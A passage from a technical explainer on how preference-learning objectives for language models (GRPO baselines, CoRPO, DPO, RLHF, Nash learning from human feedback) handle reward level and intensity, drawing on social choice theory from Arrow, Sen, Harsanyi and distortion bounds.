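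Finally, the averaging argument assumes that the responses come from the policy being updated. In practice they often come from a slightly older version, and developers correct for this with the clipped probability ratio in GRPO's objective. Han and Hu show that with clipping, adding a constant to every raw reward does change the average update, so the choice of baseline affects the update's direction as well as its noise. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), in a method that caps the ratio, a negative baseline holds back responses whose probability has already grown past the cap, and a positive one pushes them further. On a scale where zero is acceptable, a group of bad responses has a negative mean, so subtracting the mean would mildly hold back the responses past the cap, which a baseline of zero doesn't do.

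### Measuring against a fixed zero

An obvious alternative is to stop comparing the responses with each other and use zero, the level of a just acceptable response, as the baseline. In a group of A and B, the advantages are then −8 and −6. Each sampled response with advantage a changes its own logit by a(1 − π) and every other logit by −a times that response's probability. Adding the two contributions gives

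$$\begin{aligned}
A:&\quad -8(0.55)+6(0.45)=-1.7\\
B:&\quad +8(0.45)-6(0.55)=+0.3\\
C:&\quad +8(0.10)+6(0.10)=+1.4
\end{aligned}$$

C now rises the most, although the group didn't contain it. B still rises a little despite its advantage of −6, because pushing A down raises B by more than B's own penalty lowers it.

However, C's rise does not depend on its quality. When all the sampled responses are bad, a fixed zero raises every unsampled response by an amount that depends only on how likely that response already is. If the remaining 10% were a still more dangerous dose with a reward of −20, its logit would also rise by 1.4. Training would correct this only when the policy sampled that dose.

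Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, proved that these corrections work out on average for right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose each wrong response gets a fixed advantage of −c. Let p be the chance of a right answer and q = 1 − p the chance of a wrong one. In an all-wrong group, each response is a random draw from the policy's wrong responses, and the average of ∇log π over those is ∇q/q. An all-wrong group occurs with probability q^G, so such groups contribute on average

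$$-c\,q^{G}\,\frac{\nabla q}{q}=c\,q^{G-1}\,\nabla p=-\frac{c}{G}\,\nabla q^{G}$$

This direction raises p and lowers q^G, the chance that all G attempts fail. All-wrong groups can therefore make right answers more likely even though they contain none. Training suppresses each wrong response about as often as the policy produces it, and over many groups the lost probability goes to right answers. A single all-wrong group doesn't guarantee this, because it also raises the probability of wrong responses it doesn't contain.

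The theorem assumes fresh samples, no clipping and no KL penalty. The push is also very weak when right answers are rare. If the only right answer has a one-in-a-million chance, its logit moves by about a millionth of c. If the policy can't produce a right answer at all, ∇p is zero and so is the push.

All-wrong groups can make up a large share of training. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four answers from a 9-billion-parameter model working on grade-school maths problems. About 55% of the groups were all wrong and 14.5% were all right, so subtracting the mean reward left nothing to learn from in 69% of them. The chance that a group of G answers is all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that each answer is right. If p were 25% for every prompt, this would happen in only 32% of groups. The actual share is higher because prompts differ in difficulty, and many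 had a p close to 0 or 1, where such groups are most likely.

### CoRPO's rule for failed responses

Garg and colleagues start from the premise that a failed response should never get a positive advantage. Their method, CoRPO, uses as its baseline either the group mean or a fixed threshold for acceptable responses, whichever is higher. When every response in a group fails, the baseline is the threshold, so they all get negative advantages. Once the group mean is above the threshold, the baseline is the mean, as in GRPO.

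The three-response example counts against this premise as a general rule. B fails, but its reward is 0.3 above the policy's average, so the exact gradient of expected reward raises B's logit. A negative advantage also doesn't guarantee that a failure becomes less likely. With a threshold of zero, CoRPO gives B an advantage of −6, but B's logit still rises when the group consists of A and B.

No reward in the example is above zero, so CoRPO's baseline is always zero. Because a constant baseline doesn't change the average update, CoRPO's average update is the exact gradient and has the same direction as the average update from subtracting the mean. Something similar holds for any prompt when groups are large, since the group mean then hardly varies and the baseline is almost constant. If CoRPO helps, the benefit must come from effects in small groups, from clipping or from the path training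 takes.

The mean of a small group falls below the policy's true average about half the time, which makes every advantage in that group too high. Garg and colleagues think these overestimates do more harm than underestimates, because they lead the policy to concentrate too early on a few responses. Their method, CoRPO, removes many of the overestimates by putting a floor under the baseline. In their training runs, it did slightly better than GRPO on problems outside the training domain.

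The premise is also limited to tasks where correctness is objective and the scores are poorly calibrated, which makes it much more plausible. If A and B are simply wrong, and the gap between −8 and −6 is an accident of the scoring, moving from A to B gains nothing. But if B's dose really is less harmful, the move is an improvement, and the premise has no basis in expected reward.

### DPO on a fixed pair

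Suppose an annotator prefers B to A and DPO trains on that choice. If each response has its own logit, the update raises B's logit, lowers A's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged. Subtracting the mean reward in a group of A and B has the same effect. But the averaging argument doesn't apply to DPO, because DPO learns from a fixed dataset. Unless an annotator also compared C with another response, no later step pushes the policy from B toward C.

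In a real network, responses share parameters, so the probability of the chosen response can fall as well. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start at 0.10. During training, the chosen response falls to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01. The gap in implicit reward, which was zero, is now

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{0.05}{0.10}-\log\frac{0.01}{0.10}\right]=\beta\log 5$$

With β at 1, the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.18. The combined probability of the two responses has fallen from 0.20 to 0.06, so 0.14 has moved to responses that nobody labelled. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to 0.50 and the rejected one had stayed at 0.10. If both responses name dangerous doses, the model would then give a dangerous dose at least 60% of the time. The actual outcome could be much better or even worse, depending on which responses gained the 0.14.

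Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, use the term "likelihood underdetermination" to mean that the loss fixes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but not their size. Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. Once the ratio is large, the updates also become very small, whatever the probabilities are.

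They trace the problem to a penalty hidden in the DPO loss, which they show is equivalent to a sum of two terms. One term rewards each response for how often it wins, and the other penalises movement away from the reference policy. In practice, developers compute the penalty only on labelled pairs, where it depends only on the gap within each pair. If it covered all possible responses and an optimal policy existed, training would multiply the probability of every unlabelled response by the same factor. Responses that usually win would get a higher factor, and those that usually lose would get a lower one. This would rule out the first outcome above, where unlabelled responses gain about 18% and the chosen one loses half its probability.

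In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF problem in which the KL penalty covers only labelled responses. If some unlabelled response has a reward at least as high as the labelled ones, the best policies for that version cut every labelled response, including the chosen one, to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability. A prompt with two bad candidates and an unlabelled safe refusal meets this condition.

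When both responses are bad, training should lower the probability of both. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that a policy should imitate both responses if both are good and forget both if both are bad, but the preference label is the same in either case. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell during training, but that alone doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

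*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains when the probability lost by the labelled responses goes to better ones. Even if all the labelled responses are mediocre, a network can generalise from the pairs and raise the probability of a response that nobody labelled, provided the differences between better and worse responses also point toward the best one. The data must cover those differences. Without any generalisation, as in the example with separate logits, DPO can just raise the probability of the better of two poor responses.

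### When DPO and RLHF come apart

RLHF's reward model is trained on the same comparisons, so its scores for unlabelled responses are also guesses. But RLHF samples from the current policy and computes the KL penalty on those samples, so the penalty rises if probability moves to responses that the reference policy almost never gives, a check that DPO lacks. Song and colleagues proved that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the reference policy gives reasonable probability to every response that any candidate policy might produce. RLHF needs this only for policies near the reference.

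Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different dividing line. The optimal RLHF policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference policy favours the losing response strongly enough, the optimal policy still gives that response more often than the winning one. One theorem states that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the optimal policy gives the winning response more often for every pair in the dataset.

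Suppose the reference policy produces the losing response 50 times as often as the winning one, the winner's reward is 2 points higher, and β is 1. The optimal RLHF policy multiplies the winner's odds by e², or about 7.4, so the loser is still about 6.8 times as likely as the winner. This policy has a DPO loss of only 0.13 on the pair, down from 0.69 at the start. The paper is right that a policy can have a low DPO loss and still usually give the worse response.

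However, the condition doesn't determine whether DPO and RLHF have different solutions. If many annotators judge this pair, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the winner gets 88% of their votes. The DPO loss on those votes is lowest when the winner's odds have grown by a factor of e², which is the RLHF solution, even though the pair violates the condition. The proof that the methods differ instead treats the label as fixed, so the same response wins every time. Widening the gap between the two responses then always lowers the DPO loss, and no finite gap is best. The same argument works for pairs that satisfy the condition, so with one fixed label per pair, DPO and RLHF have different solutions whatever the reference policy prefers.

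## What social choice theory says about intensity and comparison between people

Alignment training combines thousands of choices from different people and prompts, and most datasets record little about how much was at stake in each choice. Economists have studied a similar problem since the middle of the twentieth century. For example, a planner ranking projects for a town that can build only one has to weigh a large benefit to one resident against small losses to several others. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences or welfare into a collective judgment, and it has exact results about what the planner can do with each kind of information about the residents.

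### Social welfare functionals

Let uᵢ(x) be the utility of person i under option x, a number for how well off that person would be. A social welfare functional, a concept the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, is a rule that turns everyone's utilities for all the options into one ranking. For example, utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of utilities, and maximin ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person.

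Different numbers can carry the same information, such as a length given in inches or in centimetres. An informational basis is a list of the rescalings that leave the information unchanged. A rule respects this basis if none of those rescalings changes its ranking. Earlier, we used the same kind of test to sort training objectives by the changes in reward that don't affect them.

Suppose person 1 has a utility of 10 under option A and 9 under B, while person 2 has 0 under A and 5 under B.

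| Change to the utilities | Sum, A and B | Winner by sum | Lowest utility, A and B | Winner by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 14 | B | 0 and 5 | B |
| Add 100 to person 1's | 110 and 114 | B | 0 and 5 | B |
| Multiply person 1's by 10 | 100 and 95 | A | 0 and 5 | B |
| Add 100 to person 2's | 110 and 114 | B | 10 and 9 | A |
| Cube everyone's | 1,000 and 854 | A | 0 and 125 | B |

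Utilitarianism depends on the two people's units but not on where either scale starts. Maximin depends on who is worse off than whom, so shifting one person's scale can change the winner, but any change that keeps all the utilities in the same order, such as cubing them, doesn't change its ranking.

The main informational bases differ in whether each person's scale can change separately:

| Informational basis | Rescalings with no effect | What the planner can compare between people |
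|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | A separate increasing function for each person | Neither levels nor gains |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Neither levels nor gains |
| Cardinal, comparable units | a·uᵢ + bᵢ | Gains and losses |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | The same increasing function for everyone | Levels |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | a·uᵢ + b | Levels, gains and losses |

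The multipliers are all above zero. A subscript means that the number can differ from person to person.

### Arrow's and Sen's impossibility theorems

Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory in 1951, assumed that planners know only the order in which each person ranks the options. He asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are.
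- **Weak Pareto:** If everyone is better off under x than under y, the rule ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The ranking of x and y depends only on how people fare under x and y, and not on any third option.
- **Non-dictatorship:** No single person's preferences always decide the ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three options and two or more people. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If one person ranks the options x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x and a third ranks them z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one, so every option loses to another.

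Knowing the size of each person's gaps might seem to solve the problem. Sen proved in 1970 that it doesn't if each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit and starting point. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short argument. Independence lets the rule use only two numbers per person, the utilities under the two options it is comparing. Suppose those are 9 and 10, and an increasing function φ turns them into 2 and 1,000. Multiplying by 998 and subtracting 8,980 does exactly the same. In general, for two different utilities v and w, the straight line through the old and new values has slope

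$$a=\frac{\varphi(v)-\varphi(w)}{v-w}>0$$

For any two options, any change to a person's scores that preserves their order can be made by changing the unit and starting point of that person's scale. The rule can therefore use only the order, and Arrow's theorem applies again. Because the unit is arbitrary, the size of a gap between two options is meaningful only relative to another gap on the same scale. That comparison requires a third option, and the rule can't use one under independence.

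### How comparable units lead to utilitarianism

The impossibility disappears when units of utility can be compared between people. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and invariance on an unrestricted domain with at least three options. Strong Pareto requires x to rank above y if nobody is worse off under x and somebody is better off. Anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same if people exchange their utility functions. Invariance requires it to stay the same if each uᵢ is replaced with a·uᵢ + bᵢ, where a is the same for everyone, which keeps units comparable.

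The two-person example shows how the proof works. As pairs of utilities, A is (10, 0) and B is (9, 5). Person 1's scale has no fixed starting point, so we can subtract 9 from both of person 1's utilities, which makes A (1, 0) and B (0, 5). Independence and strong Pareto together imply that the ranking depends only on the utilities, not on which options they belong to. With anonymity, this makes (1, 0) as good as (0, 1). But (0, 5) is better than (0, 1) for person 2 and no worse for person 1, so B ranks above A.

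The same steps show that any two pairs with equal sums are equally good. With more people, we can apply the argument to two of them at a time. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that if the planner drops anonymity, weighted sums also become possible, and the axioms don't determine the weights.

Having comparable units also means knowing how much larger one person's gap is than another's. Suppose one person gains 10 from a change while two others lose 4 and 3. The total rises by 3. If the gain is 5 instead, the total falls by 2, although the order of the three gaps is the same. Roberts proved that, under Arrow's conditions, a rule using only the order of the gaps between the two options being compared must add up the utilities of two people and ignore everyone else. Gaps involving other options can supply the missing sizes. Labels such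 as "slightly better" and "much better" give an order of gaps, so on their own they are not enough for utilitarianism.

### How comparable levels lead to the worst-off

Suppose the planner can tell who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. Blackorby and Bossert report that anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity (small changes in utility don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking) then allow only rules based on the utility of one position. Such a rule could rank options by the utility of the worst-off person, which is maximin, or by that of the second-worst-off or the best-off.

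d'Aspremont and Gevers reached a refined version called leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Besides independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, they used two axioms that utilitarianism also satisfies. One is that people who are equally well off under every option don't affect the ranking, and the other excludes the rule that always favours the best-off first. In this comparison, utilitarianism and leximin therefore differ only in their informational basis. If a planner can't compare levels, no rule can give priority to the worst-off, because nobody knows who they are.

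With at least three people and the same ethical axioms, a rule that can use comparisons of both levels and gains must still either be leximin or follow the sum whenever the sums differ. Roberts points out that even with both comparisons, we can't tell whether a society lives in abject poverty or unlimited riches, since adding the same constant to everyone's utility changes neither.

### Prompts in place of people

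These theorems are about people, but we can draw an analogy with training. A policy that always gives the same response to a given prompt corresponds to an option, each prompt corresponds to a person, and the reward for the response corresponds to that person's utility. The economists cited here did not make this comparison, and their theorems don't automatically apply to training.

Methods that discard only the level of rewards, such as subtracting the group mean, then correspond to the basis with comparable units. GRPO that also divides by the standard deviation discards the unit too, so it corresponds to the cardinal, non-comparable basis. Rankings and majority labels correspond to Arrow's basis. Whitfill and Slocum's result on which rewards rank all models identically is a close formal counterpart to the basis with comparable units, because both permit the same change, a·r + b(x).

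These objectives all allow a different constant to be added to each prompt's rewards, so none of them corresponds to comparable levels. A developer who wants to improve a model's worst answers first can't identify those answers from the information these methods keep. Adding 100 to person 2's utilities in the two-person example is the same kind of change, and it reverses the maximin ranking.

The analogy is loose in two ways. First, anonymity is reasonable for people but often not for prompts, because a developer may want a medical question to count for more than a request for a limerick. Second, Arrow required a ranking of all the options under any preferences, whereas training needs only one good policy. If a policy gives the best response to every prompt, strong Pareto alone ranks it first, so the theorems matter only when no feasible policy is best on every prompt.

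### What giving up independence buys

GRPO seems to achieve what Sen proved impossible. It ignores the unit and level of each prompt's rewards, yet no single prompt dictates the result. It can do this because it violates independence, as does a rule called relative utilitarianism. This rule first rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then adds them up:

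$$s_i(x)=\frac{u_i(x)-\min_z u_i(z)}{\max_z u_i(z)-\min_z u_i(z)}$$

Suppose the two people also consider a third option, C, which has a utility of 0 for person 1 and 2 for person 2. The rescaled totals are then 1 for A and 1.9 for B. If C's utilities are 9.5 and 50 instead, the totals become 1 for A and 0.1 for B. The ranking of A and B reverses, although neither person's utility for A or B has changed.

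Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, has the same effect. With the first version of C, person 1's preference for A over B is 0.22 standard deviations and person 2's preference for B over A is 2.43. With the second version, these become 2.45 and 0.22. In GRPO, the other responses in the group take the place of C, so the weight of a gap depends partly on which responses the policy happened to sample.

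Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study this kind of rescaling for people and for moral theories that someone is unsure about. They tentatively favour dividing each person's or theory's scale by its standard deviation, so that all the scales have the same variance. They leave a scale unchanged if it rates all options equally, because normalising it would mean dividing by zero.

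However, they distinguish a narrow version, which normalises over the options in a single decision, from a broad one, which normalises over all the decisions someone might face. GRPO resembles the narrow version. They reject the narrow version partly because it can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. When a decision has only two options, rescaling makes everyone's gap between them the same size, so adding up the gaps is the same as majority voting, which can produce these cycles.

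*Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) argues that social choice rules that give up independence can still compare people, but in a different way. Many theorists had concluded from rules like relative utilitarianism that giving up independence removes the need for comparisons between people. Changing a person's unit or starting point never changes the ratio between two of their gaps. For example, Person 1's gap between A and B is, in any units, a tenth of their gap between A and the first version of C. Relative utilitarianism compares such ratios between people. It needs the other options because they set the range against which it measures each gap.

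Another example is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Baccelli describes this as comparing personal data other than welfare. The ranking rewards in *From Absolute to Relative* are Borda scores divided by their maximum, so they give a step in rank the same value on every prompt, as the Borda count does for every voter.

On Baccelli's account, GRPO still compares prompts. It treats one standard deviation of reward on one prompt as equal to one standard deviation on any other. That may be a useful convention when raw scores are unreliable, but it is a poor one when the stakes differ as much as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of medical errors and spelling.

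### When the scale needs a fixed zero

So far, the people have been the same under every option. If their number can vary, the level of the scale matters even when the planner only adds up utilities. Two people with utilities of 5 each have a larger total than three people with 3 each, 10 against 9. Adding 10 to every utility changes the totals to 30 and 39, which reverses the ranking. The constant no longer cancels because it is added twice for the smaller population and three times for the larger one.

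Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, therefore set zero at a neutral life, one that is neither worth living nor worse than no life at all. Their preferred rule, critical-level utilitarianism, ranks options by

$$\sum_{i\in N(x)}\big(u_i(x)-c\big)$$

where N(x) is the set of people who exist under option x, and c is the utility at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. They want c to be above zero. Otherwise, a huge population with lives barely worth living could outrank a smaller one whose members all live well. They also show that two fixed points are enough to make everyone's utilities fully comparable, provided each person's scale is cardinal. If 0 stands for a neutral life and 1 for an excellent life on every scale, no room remains for changing the unit or the level.

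The average is less sensitive to the level, but adding a life not worth living can raise it. If two people have utilities of −10, adding a third with −5 raises the average from −10 to about −8.3. GRPO similarly gives a positive advantage to a bad response that beats its group's average. In GRPO, though, raising one response's probability lowers the probability of others, so the bad response replaces worse ones. The average is a reasonable standard for that replacement, but not for deciding whether to add a prompt to a dataset or whether a model should answer at all.

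A zero is also necessary when choosing nothing can become an option. A doctor who knows only that one drug is better than another can't tell whether either is better than no treatment. If "no treatment" is scored too, the difference between its score and each drug's shows whether that drug is better, and the scale no longer needs a zero. Likewise, a model can learn when to refuse from relative rewards alone if a refusal is among the responses compared.

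A fixed zero can sometimes replace a common unit. Baccelli describes a rule for positive utilities that multiplies them instead of adding them. If A gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and B gives them 9 and 5, the products are 10 and 45. Multiplying person 1's utilities by any positive number scales both products equally, so B still ranks higher. But the zero must be fixed in advance. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that if everyone's scale starts at the same arbitrary point and the units can differ between people, the planner is back to the cardinal, non-comparable basis.

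### The case against using intensity

Some economists doubted that comparing utilities between people means anything. Lionel Robbins made this objection famous in the 1930s, and Arrow wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". On this view, we can learn from a person's choices how they rank the options, and perhaps the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not how those gaps compare with anyone else's. But in a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), Robbins called the practical implications of one such disagreement "very slender".

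The strength of this objection depends on what utility measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that comparisons between people are harder to justify for private pleasure than for objective goods. The same distinction applies to rewards. We can count the people a wrong dose would injure, whereas there may be no common unit for two annotators' enjoyment of a poem.

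A second objection is that people can exaggerate. In the two-person example, person 1 can make A win by reporting 100 and 90 instead of 10 and 9. Normalising everyone's scores would make this exaggeration useless but wouldn't stop other lies. With three options, a voter whose true scores are 1, 0.9 and 0 can report 1, 0 and 0 to help their favourite beat a close rival. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no such normalisation is immune to lying if it respects unanimity and has no dictator.

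People can gain by misreporting rankings, just as they can by exaggerating scores. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, then under every non-dictatorial rule that accepts all rankings and always picks a single winner, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. So the risk of exaggeration counts against unrestricted scores, but it isn't a decisive reason to prefer rankings.

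If a group gives each option the median of its members' grades, no member can bring that median closer to the grade they think the option deserves by reporting a different one. Members may still have a reason to lie when the grades decide which option wins. Grades must also mean the same thing to everyone, but some people grade more harshly than others.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, separate political decisions, where people may try to manipulate the result, from an observer's judgment about what is best. An annotator who rates answers for other people's use is in some ways more like the observer, with little to gain from exaggerating. Users whose feedback changes a product they rely on are more like voters.

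The third objection is that a simple sum doesn't give people an equal voice. Someone with intense preferences, or just a habit of using large numbers, can outweigh many others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend scaling each person's scores to equal variance as a way to give everyone an equal say, and one vote per person has a similar appeal.

Sen replied that equality can take several forms. We could set everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, or set the worst to 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. The two methods can rank options differently. Suppose one person scores A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 10 and 10. B has a higher total than A under the first method (1.1 to 1), but A has a higher total under the second (about 0.91 to 0.59). The *Stanford Encyclopedia* also raises the problem of expensive tastes. If everyone's best option counts as 1,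 then when each person has their favourite, someone content with cheap food counts as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar.

### Harsanyi's and Sen's replies

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that choices under risk can measure the intensity of preferences. If someone is indifferent between a middling option and a coin toss between their best and worst options, the middling option lies halfway between the other two in utility. Harsanyi assumed that every individual and society choose consistently between gambles, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

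The theorem supports adding utilities but doesn't determine their weights. Blackorby and colleagues derive equal weights by adding anonymity to a version that covers many possible sets of preferences, but they assume that units of utility are comparable between people. They also assume that a person's choices under risk reveal how good outcomes are for that person, but those choices might partly reflect a dislike of risk itself. Peter Diamond and Sen made another objection. If two people equally need a medicine and there is one dose, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them, but a sum of expected utilities ranks these choices as equal.

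Sen replied to the sceptics that rough comparisons are often enough. He gave the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the total loss of all the other Romans. We can judge this without an exact exchange rate between people's utilities. A planner can consider every exchange rate that seems reasonable and rank one option above another only if it has the larger sum under all of them. In the two-person example, A gives person 1 one point more than B, and B gives person 2 five points more than A. B has the larger sum unless one of person 1's points is worth at least five of person 2's.

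Roberts adds that information can be meaningful even when it is missing. A planner who has only rankings can try to estimate how much better each option is than the next. If nothing suggests that one step in a ranking is larger than another, the best estimate is that all steps are equal, and adding them up across people gives the Borda count. This is a utilitarian case for learning from rankings when no other information is available. By the same reasoning, equal steps are no longer the best estimate once someone knows that one step separates a safe dose from a dangerous one and another separates two spellings.

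## Bounds on the welfare lost by learning from comparisons

Comparisons by real people carry a little more information than a ranking, because people choose less consistently when two responses are nearly equally good. Social choice theorists have worked out how much average utility a developer can lose by learning from such comparisons, though only for one prompt at a time and in the worst case.

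Developers lose some information when they pool many people's choices. Suppose response y gives everyone a utility of 2. In one population, y′ also gives everyone 2. In another, y′ gives 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Each response wins half the comparisons in both populations, because indifferent people choose at random and the opposed halves cancel out. The difference between the populations doesn't matter to a utilitarian, since the average is 2 in every case, but Halpern and colleagues point out that it matters to a developer who wants utility to be shared evenly. A rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them ranks y above y′ in the second population (2 × 2 against 3 × 1) and treats them as equal in the first. The lost information matters to utilitarians too when the two sides differ in both size and strength of feeling.

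### What inconsistent choices reveal

Suppose 51% of people prefer y to y′ by 0.1, and 49% prefer y′ to y by 0.9. On average, y′ is better by 0.39. If everyone chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, y wins a comparison with probability

$$P(y\succ y') = 0.51\,\sigma(0.1\,\eta) + 0.49\,\sigma(-0.9\,\eta)$$

| η | Majority members who pick their favourite | Minority members who pick their favourite | Comparisons y wins |
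|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 71% | 41% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 32% |
| 50 | 99% | almost 100% | 50.7% |

With η at 5, people in the majority often pick the response they like slightly less, while people in the minority almost never pick the one they like less. So y′, the better response, wins most comparisons, and a method that follows the vote chooses it. With η at 50, nearly everyone picks their favourite, and the worse response wins the vote. The result flips at an η of about 39, so more consistent annotators can make the outcome worse.

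The reason is the shape of the logistic function. Near zero it is almost a straight line, so when η is small the win rate is roughly ½ plus η/4 times the average gap, and following the vote means following average utility. Further from zero the curve flattens, so when η is large a gap of 0.9 counts for hardly more than a gap of 0.1. Halpern and colleagues note that any curve other than a straight line causes this problem. Even with two responses, two populations can produce the same win rates but have different average utilities.

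### Rewards fitted to a mixed population

RLHF fits one reward to everybody's choices. That reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random response from the comparison data. If people disagree, the reward is neither any one person's utility nor the average utility. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of the theorem about Borda rankings back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

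The proof is short. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people's choices that y wins against z. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, its derivative with respect to each reward r(y) is zero, which gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]}_{\text{Borda score of } y} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

where 𝔼 averages over the responses z in the comparison data. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

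The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each response. Real reward models share parameters between responses, which can make the outcome worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when rewards must be linear in a fixed set of features, the fitted reward can rank one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first.

Borda scores favour responses that do fairly well against most alternatives, which can mean a sensible compromise or a bland answer that nobody much likes. They also depend on which alternatives are in the data. In this example, η is 5:

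| Response | Utility for 6.3% of people | Utility for 93.7% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.187 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.063 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.937 |

Response a is better than b on average and beats it in 69% of direct comparisons. Both usually lose to c, but b wins 6.9% of its comparisons with c, while a wins only 4.8%. If c appears in the data more than about 18 times as often as a or b, b gets the higher Borda score and the higher reward. The extra copies of c could be paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives responses with many near-duplicates less weight in the loss.

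### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio from social choice theory called distortion. If ū(π) is the average utility of policy π over all people, then

$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case of}\;\; \frac{\bar u(\text{best permitted policy})}{\bar u(\text{policy the method produces})}$$

A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 3 means it can end up with a third of the best average utility. Distortion measures the worst case over all populations whose utilities lie between 0 and 1.

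Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person contributes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when the number of responses is large. They abbreviate this to (½ + o(1))η, where o(1) is a quantity that vanishes as η grows. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proof uses a population in which every comparison is a coin toss.

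For example, suppose η is 5 and about 20% of people value response a at 1 and all other responses at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and all other responses at 0.1. The small group's strong preference exactly balances the large group's weak one, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The average utility of a is about 0.20 and that of each other response is 0.08. But nothing in the data distinguishes a from the rest, so with a hundred responses a method can do little better than pick one at random. Its average utility is then about 0.08, and choosing a would give nearly 2.5 times as much.

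Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero utility is set, even though comparisons contain no information about the level of utility. In the 51–49 example, suppose everyone's less preferred response has a utility of 0. The average utility is 0.441 for y′ and 0.051 for y, so choosing y gives a ratio of 8.6. If we add 0.1 to the utilities of the minority and 0.9 to those of the majority, everyone's choices stay the same but the ratio drops to 1.7. The loss in utility is 0.39 in both cases. Distortion can also be large when the loss is tiny. The coin-toss example approaches its worst ratio of 2.53 only as the 0.1 shrinks toward zero, which also shrinks the average utility of every response toward zero.

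### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It predicts how often people prefer one response to another, instead of fitting a reward, and uses those win rates as the payoffs in a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and the one people prefer wins. The goal of training is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent, usually found by playing the policy against versions of itself. Since both players have the same options, such a policy wins at least half the time against any other permitted policy. With one prompt and no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other in direct comparisons, the lottery always picks it. If three responses beat each other in a symmetrical cycle, it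 picks each a third of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the method's inventors expected it to produce more diverse responses than reward-based training.

The proof that it reaches the lower bound uses two straight lines. For gaps between 0 and 1, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope η/4, and above the line joining its values at 0 and 1, which has slope ηℓ, where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η. Averaging over people gives

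$$P(x\succ z)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\Big[\tfrac14\,\bar u(x) - \ell\,\bar u(z)\Big]$$

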